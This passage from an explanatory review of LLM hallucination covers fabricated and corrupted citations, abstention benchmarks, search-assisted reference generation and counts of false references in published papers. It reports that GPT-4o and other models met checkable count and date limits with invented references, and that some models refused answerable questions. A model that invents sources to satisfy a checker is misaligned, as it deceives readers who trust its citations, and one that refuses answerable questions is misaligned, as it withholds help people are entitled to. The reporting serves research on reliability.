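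Scoring every answer with FActScore would have been too slow, so they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. The reward model can hallucinate too. If its training data included high scores for claims it couldn't verify, it will also give high scores to other unfamiliar claims, and the language model trained on those scores will learn to produce more of them.

The experiment compared two reward models. The standard one learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which had learned many facts that Llama 2 7B had not. The conservative one learned from Llama 2 7B's own answers. Those answers were mostly false on unfamiliar subjects, so the conservative model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The table shows the share of claims in the final answers that were true.

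| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with the conservative reward model produced answers with at least as many true facts as supervised fine-tuning alone, and far fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show by Jim Henson, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and his owner Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is also wrong but includes fewer invented details.

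FActScore supplied the scores for both training and the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well on FActScore. The conservative reward model had also trained on answers from the same model whose answers it later scored, which could have made it more accurate for reasons unrelated to caution. And the answers were short compared with a literature review, since the supervised examples were the first sentences of Wikipedia articles.

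### Can fine-tuning spoil facts the model already had?

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar examples can also damage its answers to familiar questions. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, with and without random sampling. They called a fact unknown if the model never got it right, and highly known if the model got it right with all ten prompts when random sampling was off.

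The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the examples. The table shows how models fine-tuned on different kinds of facts did on test questions about highly known facts.

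| Facts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right without random sampling | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only with random sampling | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The last row is a problem for prediction 6, which says that errors are rare where the model has the fact. After long training on unknown facts, the model got wrong 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before. Gekhman and colleagues think it had learned a general habit of answering without drawing on what it knew. The damage also spread to types of question absent from the fine-tuning data, which fits that explanation. But the training may instead have erased the facts, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. In that case the model had a gap by the time of the test, and the errors are compatible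 with gap-filling.

Developers can avoid much of the damage by stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the data. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 made sure its fine-tuning examples matched what it had learned in pretraining.

They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The results below are for training data with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, with training stopped at the best point. The shares for the relabelled version and both scores are calculated from the paper's figures.

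| Answers to unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score at $t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | −14 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | +14 |

For every 100 questions, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and seven right ones. A right-or-wrong benchmark would rank the relabelled model lower, 36 against 43, but subtracting a point for each error would rank it higher. These measurements from a real model show the bias that Kalai and colleagues describe. The experiment covered only one model and short questions, so the ratio of wrong to right answers removed could be quite different for long answers.

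### When the request leaves no room for a gap

Users can also make it hard for a model to abstain. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write a total of 36 academic-style documents, then checked the references against three databases. Documents written under stricter citation demands had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such demands, documents more often contained unsupported claims about concepts than fabricated citations.

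A looser prompt may change the kind of error without making the text more reliable. In the audit, models told not to cite anything produced no formal citations, but a text without references can still contain false statements. Davis and Mahmoud conclude that hallucination depends on the structure of the task as well as the difficulty of the topic. But their 36 documents amount to only nine per system if divided evenly, and a database search can identify an invalid reference much more reliably than an unsupported idea.

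*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tested some of the demands separately. Four models received 144 research questions without access to search and produced 17,443 references. The basic prompt asked for a paragraph with exactly five citations. Another also required all the papers to come from a given period, typically the five years up to 2025. A third asked for a survey of several approaches to the topic, with eight citations. The table shows the share of references that software matched to a real work.

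| Model | Basic prompt | Restricted years | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

These figures are somewhat too low, because the software left many references unclassified. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of those by hand and found that 4 were real, 16 were fabricated and 15 remained unclear.

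When asked for references from a restricted period, GPT-4o still gave five per answer. Only about 14 of its 720 references matched a real work, yet just 0.1% fell outside the permitted period. The model met the requirements for number and date, which a reader can check from the list alone, but rarely cited a real work, which a reader can confirm only by searching.

Training could encourage a model to invent a citation instead of leaving a gap. IFEval, one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, uses a program to check whether a model has followed its instructions. If the instruction were to give five references, a program that only counted them would pass five invented ones and fail three real ones.

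A longer reference list doesn't always lower accuracy. Claude Sonnet gave about 1.9 confirmed references per answer to the basic prompt and 3.8 to the survey prompt, so nearly two of the three additional references were real. A survey can include well-known papers on any approach to a topic, so the model can use more of the papers it has stored. This fits prediction 2, that errors depend on how many references the prompt calls for relative to how many suitable papers the model has stored. Qwen's accuracy fell on the same prompt, perhaps because it had fewer suitable papers to draw on.

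### How often models decline, and what it costs

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) measured how readily models guess when they are allowed to abstain. The benchmark, from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models couldn't search, and their instructions were to answer only if they were confident and to treat abstaining as better than a wrong answer.

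The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule for $t = 0.5$. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, but this is not the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get fully right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}.$$

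GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. The table gives results from November 2025, with the shares of wrong and other answers calculated similarly. Newer models have since replaced the ones listed.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
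|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 made about ten more errors per 100 questions because it more often answered when it lacked the information. This tendency may also explain why GPT-5 gave so many invalid references in Xu and colleagues' tests.

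The ranking depends on the penalty. If each error lost a model 9 points, as at $t = 0.9$, all four models would score far below zero, and Claude 4.5 Haiku would come first despite giving the fewest correct answers. The models might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty. Penalties can also reward unhelpful behaviour. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested, but even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

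When Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling made a model more cautious, it lost some correct answers. A comparison between two models in *KGHaluBench* (2026) suggests that this loss is avoidable. *KGHaluBench* tested whether models could correctly describe various people, places and other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both got 38.8% right. Llama got 30.0% wrong and declined the rest, about 31%, while Gemma got 58.7% wrong and declined fewer than 3%. This is weaker evidence than the relabelling, which started from the same model both times, because Llama might have given more correct answers if it had declined less often.

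How much a model loses depends on how well it can tell which questions it can answer. *Know2Guess* (2026) measures this ability by mixing answerable questions with ones the model should decline.

| Model | Declined when it should | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 93.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.8% | 32.9% |

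Qwen3-8B never answered a question that it should have declined, but it also refused 36% of the answerable ones. It might have got some of those wrong, so the loss in correct answers may be smaller than 36%. Qwen3.5-9B declined almost all the questions it should have and refused far fewer answerable ones. A model can therefore avoid nearly all of these errors without refusing as many answerable questions as Qwen3-8B did, at least on questions like these.

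Leaving out doubtful references usually means giving a shorter list. GPT-5-mini had the lowest fabrication rate in the 2026 audit and some of the shortest lists, and it also declined about half the questions in *KGHaluBench*. Xu and colleagues fixed the number of references, so a model that left out doubtful ones would have broken its instructions.

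## Does looking references up solve the problem?

A model with a search tool can look for the missing details instead of inventing a reference or leaving it out. According to Prediction 5, supplying the missing information should remove the errors. Search tests this only indirectly, because it may not find the information or may return something false.

### Finding the details of 931 papers

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports an experiment with three models that could search the web, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers, one at a time, and asked for the reference in BibTeX, a format that stores each part of a reference in its own field. The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were famous, some had hardly any citations, and some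 dated from 2025 or 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Even 50.9% overstates their accuracy, because the researchers counted the author field as correct if the first author's surname matched, and the prompt had already supplied that name. When they required every author's surname to match, accuracy in this field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

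Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, got 3.5% partly right, fabricated 1.8% and took 1.0% from a different paper or version, so they filled in only 6.3% of the fields wrongly or incompletely. This is a clear improvement on the results without search, but the experiment mainly measures corrupted citations, because every request named a real paper and the models had little opportunity to make up a whole work.

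### Memory or poor indexing?

Accuracy depended more on the type of paper than on the field or the model. The table shows the share of correct fields.

| Model | Popular papers | Little-cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| All three | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The researchers conclude from the drop of 27.7 percentage points between popular and recent papers that models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, so a failure to search doesn't explain the drop. The researchers say a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs its details from memory instead of copying them.

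This matters for Prediction 5. If a model is given the correct record and still writes a wrong page number, supplying the information hasn't removed the error. If the search never found the page number, the gap remains, and the gap-filling account predicts the error.

Another of the researchers' findings supports the second explanation. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, so it could not have memorised the published details of either group. The researchers attribute the drop to search engines having indexed fewer of the newest papers. This could also explain much of the drop from popular to recent papers, because hundreds of web pages repeat the details of a famous paper and very few mention a new one.

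Gemini's results also suggest that search matters. It was no better than Claude on popular papers but almost 29 points better on recent ones, although its training data ended earlier. Better search, rather than better memory, can explain that lead. Consulting more sources doesn't necessarily make search better, though. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini only eight.

Some evidence suggests that memory plays a part. GPT-5 answered 49 requests without searching, 48 of them about popular papers, and got 85.1% of the fields right. It can evidently write much of a famous reference from memory, though it may have skipped the search only for papers it knew well. These results don't show where the details come from when it does search. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the companies' software doesn't reveal whether a model copied a field from a page or reconstructed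 it. Their conclusion about memory is therefore plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish the effects of memory from those of poor indexing.

### Copying from an authoritative record

The researchers then supplied the missing details more directly. A program fetched each paper's record through Zotero, a widely used reference manager that can draw on publishers' data, and the model used the record to correct its first attempt. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of previously correct fields became wrong.

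That strongly supports Prediction 5, but an ordinary user would probably see a smaller improvement. The program looked up each paper by the web address or DOI stored in the benchmark, so it usually started with the right paper. In another version, GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves before requesting the record. GPT-5 then got 69.2% of its entries right in every field, up from 46.1%, and Claude got 70.4%, up from 53.0%.

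The researchers attribute the first version's better results to its separation of searching from correcting. The stored identifiers are a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. In the first version, GPT-5 corrected 57.1% of the details it had taken from the wrong paper, but only 15.1% when it had to find the identifier itself.

More than a fifth of the entries still contained an error after the model had seen the record. Some papers were missing from the databases, and the models sometimes left out a field. A program can avoid the copying step by exporting entries directly from a catalogue. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes an earlier test by Szeider with 104 computer science papers, in which this method gave 82.7% perfect entries, compared with 28.2% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on web search.

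Aaron Tay, who writes about academic search tools, describes a design for whole reports that works in a similar way. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025), he explains the steps:

1. A database gives every passage a unique code.
2. The model writes its answer and marks each claim with the code of a passage, without writing any authors, titles or dates.
3. An ordinary program checks that each code belongs to a passage the search returned.
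4. The program replaces the code with the stored reference.

The model never writes a reference, so it can't invent one, but it can still cite the wrong source by attaching the wrong code to a claim.

### Broken links in research reports

General research agents don't always have such a safeguard. These systems run many searches, read the results and write a long report with citations, usually as links to web pages. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links from two research agents and eight models with ordinary search. They counted a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy.

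| System | Links | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary search | 7,839 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents hallucinate links more often than models with ordinary search, at combined rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But Gemini's agent produced almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the eight search models combined. The difference may therefore be due more to Gemini's agent than to research agents in general.

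The archive check is also less cautious than Rao and colleagues suggest when they call their rates lower bounds. Many real pages were never archived, and the check counts such a page as invented if it has since disappeared. It also counts a real address that the model copied with one wrong character, although that is closer to a corrupted citation than a fabricated one. The systems in this test date from 2025 or earlier.

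Models can repair many of these links if they have a tool that tests them. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used one to check and replace their own links before giving a final answer. Rao and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of each model's final links were dead. Their detailed results for GPT-5.1 don't quite match that figure, because they list 0.6% of its links as dead and another 1.8% as probably invented. For 10% to 20% of each model's links, the tool couldn't tell whether the link worked, often because a website blocked automated visitors.

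The smaller GPT-5-nano also called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. The information it needed was in its input, so a gap in memory can't explain this.

### Working links that don't support the claim

A working link can still be a bad citation. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search, then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows results for six of the models. Newer versions have since replaced some of them.

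| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links in a GPT-5.4 report almost always lead to a relevant page, but that page supports the claim less than half the time. Search has nearly eliminated references to pages that don't exist, and the main problem is now claims attributed to pages that don't support them.

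The exact rates depend on how Onweller and colleagues measured support. A language model judged the claims and rejected any that the page contradicted, didn't mention or left uncertain. When several sentences came before a single link, the software applied the link to all of them, though some may have been the writing model's own comments, which the link wasn't there to support.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, for two models. With a limit of two calls, the cited page supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, these shares fell to 16.7% and 57.9%, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

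Accuracy fell as the supply of information grew, which Onweller and colleagues attribute to information overload, since a model with more sources has more opportunities to confuse them. If they are right, the errors came from having too much information rather than too little. But a model that has read more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, and a cited page is less likely to contain an exact figure than a general point. Comparing accuracy on the same claims at each number of calls would distinguish the two explanations.

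### Where research agents lose track of their sources

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems. Each system divides the work among several agents, which are copies of language models with different jobs. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, so that they could attribute each error to the agent that introduced it.

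Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences or extracts checked. Nvidia's AI-Q system summarised all the documents from a search at once, and 62.0% of the sentences in those summaries contained mistakes. The agents didn't all use the same model, so the number of documents may not be the only reason for the difference.

These rates include missing and incomplete citations as well as false statements. Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% started with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input didn't support. In the rest, the information was in the input, but the orchestrator cited it incompletely, didn't cite it, or relied on notes that had no source.

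A language model classified the errors, and it agreed with human judges on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Even so, the results show that an agent can break the link between a claim and its source each time it rewrites a passage, a cause of bad citations that has little to do with stored knowledge. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it original extracts instead of rewritten notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose by five percentage points.

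### What reaches print

Search tools have become common, but false references in published papers have not become rarer. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhao group that studied biographies) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints and working papers, and from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

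They looked for each cited title in several databases and in Google Scholar. Because some real works always fail to match, Zhao and colleagues used the share of unmatched references before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the increase since then. In simplified form, the estimate for a given month is

$$\text{hallucinated references} = N\,(u - u_0),$$

where $N$ is the number of references, $u$ is the share that month without a match and $u_0$ is the baseline share.

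| Source | Increase over baseline, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39 points | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21 points | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91 points | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27 points | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932. Their data end in August, so they assume that the trend continued until December. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and they suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed. The audit can't show which tools the authors used, so the rise could also have come from more people asking ordinary chatbots for references.

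False references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at most a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Authors probably add a few of a model's suggestions to the references they found themselves, without checking every one.

An audit of language-processing conferences found a similar pattern. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the field's main conferences, in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers then searched for the cited works by hand. They found at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and in 275 from 2025 (2.59%). Two-thirds of these papers had only one or two flagged references.

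The true number is probably higher, because the software checked only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv. But Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as false if it resembled a real paper but had at least two important details wrong, so their total includes some badly corrupted citations.

The false references also favour prominent researchers. Authors named in hallucinated arXiv citations were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any known researcher, but those that did match had published 68.8% more papers and received 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. This fits Prediction 3, because the names that appear most often in a field's literature are the typical ones.

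Journals and preprint sites catch only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Some of these may have been real works missing from the databases, which nobody had a reason to remove.

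Joe Shockman is more optimistic. He told Naddaf and Quill that his company's reference-checking tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in publications, which suggests that publishers catch many of them. Both findings can be true, because editors may reject most of the papers that contain false references and still leave such references in the papers they accept. One political economy journal rejected a quarter of its roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 because they contained false references.

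Lawyers have submitted invented sources too. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. An invented case in a brief is more likely to be caught than an invented paper in a long bibliography, because the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look it up.

### Why two counts of biomedical papers disagree

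Topaz and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) found 4,046 fabricated references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone.

The two methods count different things. To identify a fabricated reference, a researcher needs enough evidence to say that a particular work doesn't exist, so doubtful cases, like the 13 publications that Nature's reporters couldn't settle, stay out of the total. An excess-over-baseline estimate includes the doubtful cases, and researchers don't have to decide which ones are false. It also includes references to real works whose titles the model changed so much that the software couldn't match them.

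The excess estimate can also be too high, because it depends on the baseline staying the same. The figures for August 2025 imply that PubMed Central papers contained about

$$\frac{8{,}140}{0.0027} \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

references that month. If ordinary matching failures had risen by just 0.1 percentage points since 2022, perhaps because authors were citing more works that databases don't list, that alone would add about 3,000 references, more than a third of the estimate. The PubMed Central figures also come from a 10% sample, so the 8,140 rests on an excess of roughly 800 references.

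Most of the excess is probably real. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four sources. On arXiv, it rose more in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison for PubMed Central, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total.

A third estimate comes from Naddaf and Quill's investigation for Nature. An AI tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references were, and the reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, or more than 110,000 publications if the rate held for all 7 million or so from that year. Both figures are probably too low, because nobody checked the lower-ranked publications.

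The 4,046 references that Topaz and colleagues identified come from at most 0.16% of the papers they examined, a tenth of Nature's rate. The samples differ in subject and perhaps in period, and including years before chatbots would lower the rate. But Nature's reporters also judged references one at a time, so the excess method can't explain Nature's higher rate. The Lancet count is best read as a minimum, and the larger estimate as a plausible but uncertain total.

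### How an invented reference starts to look real

A published reference to a non-existent work can mislead readers and create false records in search tools. Google Scholar reads the bibliographies of the papers it indexes and tries to match each reference to a known document. As Tay explains, when it finds no match, it may create a record from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION" and with no abstract or text. This is useful for real works that aren't online, such as old printed reports. But an invented paper can get a record in the same way, and its citation count will rise whenever another paper cites it.

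Tay describes a non-existent paper that has 43 citations in Google Scholar. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, ChatGPT searched the web and answered that the paper existed, based on a page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the reference as false, but its answers varied with the prompt.

Some of the papers citing this work are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have created the reference by confusing two real publications. Tay warns that the dates may be wrong because the citing papers came from poor-quality sources.

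Sakai and colleagues found a more recent example in Google Scholar, a listing for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" supposedly presented at ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, but at least two later papers cite it. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that a false reference doesn't prove that the writer used AI, since the writer may have copied it from a database or imported it with a reference manager.

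When a search tool returns one of these records, the model repeats false information from its source rather than filling a gap in its memory, so better recall or more careful copying wouldn't help. Searching a curated index instead of the open web reduces the risk. According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create records for works they can't match. But these indexes still contain errors. Sakai and colleagues found a Semantic Scholar entry that left out the first author of a real report, and a model that copied it perfectly would produce a corrupted citation.

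False references also become harder to count as they spread. Zhao and colleagues accepted an unmatched title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so their audit may have missed the invented references that had spread furthest.

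## Which tasks and errors does gap-filling fail to explain?

Under Prediction 6, a model should rarely get a stored fact wrong. Some errors look like exceptions, such as the two dates GPT-4o gave for one judge's appointment, but single cases don't show how common such exceptions are. To find out, researchers have to establish what a model knows before they look for errors.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

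Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, ran such a test on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions with short answers, and asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was, and set aside the few questions with mixed results.

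They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. "Truthful" prompts told the model to be accurate, and "persona" prompts asked for help in the voice of various characters. A third kind, full of typing errors, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a hard test. "Snowballing" prompts began with three wrong answers to other questions. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added prompts that resemble ordinary requests. The table gives the share of known questions that the three models got wrong, from the best model to the worst.

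| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

In one case, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted to be truthful and accurate.

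These errors are a small part of the total. Llama knew 66.0% of the TriviaQA answers and failed all six times on 30.6%. With truthful prompts, it got 5.3% of the known questions wrong, which is 3.5% of all questions. If it still got every unknown question wrong, the share of its errors that it made despite knowing the answer was

$$\frac{3.5}{3.5 + 30.6} \approx 10\%.$$

The same calculation for Natural Questions gives about 5%. By this measure, Prediction 6 holds fairly well, because at least 90% of errors concern facts the model couldn't produce in six attempts.

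The new prompts also contained one sample question and answer instead of the original three, so the missing samples, rather than the wording, may have caused some of the errors. But they wouldn't make the result fit Prediction 6, since the model still missed a fact it had just given six times. Overly strict marking doesn't explain the errors either. Simhi and colleagues read 40 of the wrong answers and found only one that was essentially right.

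The researchers next told the models to be factual and precise whatever problems the text contained. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions but only 1% to 3% of those on unknown ones. They conclude that the two kinds of error need different remedies. But the contrast is partly due to how the questions were selected. The models had already answered every known question correctly with another prompt, so almost any change of prompt would recover some of those answers.

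*HACK* tries to confirm the distinction with steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden states to push them towards the pattern typical of right answers. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The same selection problem applies here. Steering doesn't supply any facts, so the models had either stored or guessed the "unknown" answers that it corrected, and six failures in a row don't prove that a model lacks the answer.

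Gap-filling has most trouble explaining confident errors about facts the model knows. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and how far repeated answers agreed in meaning. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew were above that cut-off.

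The threshold for calling an error "confident" was sometimes low, and for Mistral in one test it was a probability of only 50%. But in the post-trained version of Mistral, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 90% or more. Gemma 2 27B, three times the size of the other Gemma model, was at least as confident in its errors. The confident errors also tended to recur. Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA under two different prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for same-sized random sets of its errors. A gap should leave a model with several weak candidates, but in these cases the model had the right answer available and gave a high probability to a wrong one.

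### Stored facts that a model can't recall

The verdict on Prediction 6 changes if knowledge is defined more broadly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage before the fact in the article, typically about 100 words, and had it continue. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, twice in each direction. For instance, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

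GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. So for these models and facts, failed recall was a much larger problem than missing knowledge.

The test makes failed recall look common, because a model has to pass all four questions. A model that can name the club where Oasis first played, but can't name the band when given the club, counts as failing. The passage may also have helped the models guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Facts in Wikipedia probably appear in training data far more often than the page numbers of an average paper.

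Even so, the results suggest another reading of Prediction 1. In the strongest models, popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall. A fact that is rarely covered in the training data may therefore be stored in the weights but hard to recall. The same could be true of references, since a user may ask for papers by topic when the model can complete a reference only from its authors or the first words of its title. Calderon and colleagues didn't test references, so this is a conjecture.

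### When a common association displaces a rarer one

A language model can store a fact but still give a more common one in its place, which researchers call knowledge overshadowing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", a paper by Yi Tay and others. The model named Kaplan, who wrote a much more famous paper on scaling laws.

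Each such request has a part that it shares with the common fact ("scaling laws") and a part that sets it apart ("vs Model Architectures"). The model should use both. When overshadowing occurs, its probabilities drift towards what they would be if it had read only the shared part:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{shared, distinctive}) \to P(\text{answer} \mid \text{shared}).$$

Suppose the training data links "scaling laws" with Kaplan 50 times as often as with Tay. A model that ignored the rest of the title would favour Kaplan by 50 to 1.

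Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of frequency by training models from scratch on artificial sentences. The common association appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the rare one. They divided the rate at which a model wrongly gave the common answer by the rate at which it gave that answer correctly, and found that the result, $R$, followed

$$R = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $P$ is how many times more frequent the common association is, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2 to 20 times as frequent therefore does as much damage as going from 10 to 100. The formula must break down at some point, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Within the range tested, it predicted the error rates of other models, fine-tuned on made-up facts, to within 8% on average. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a follow-up, also treats this ratio as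 the main cause.

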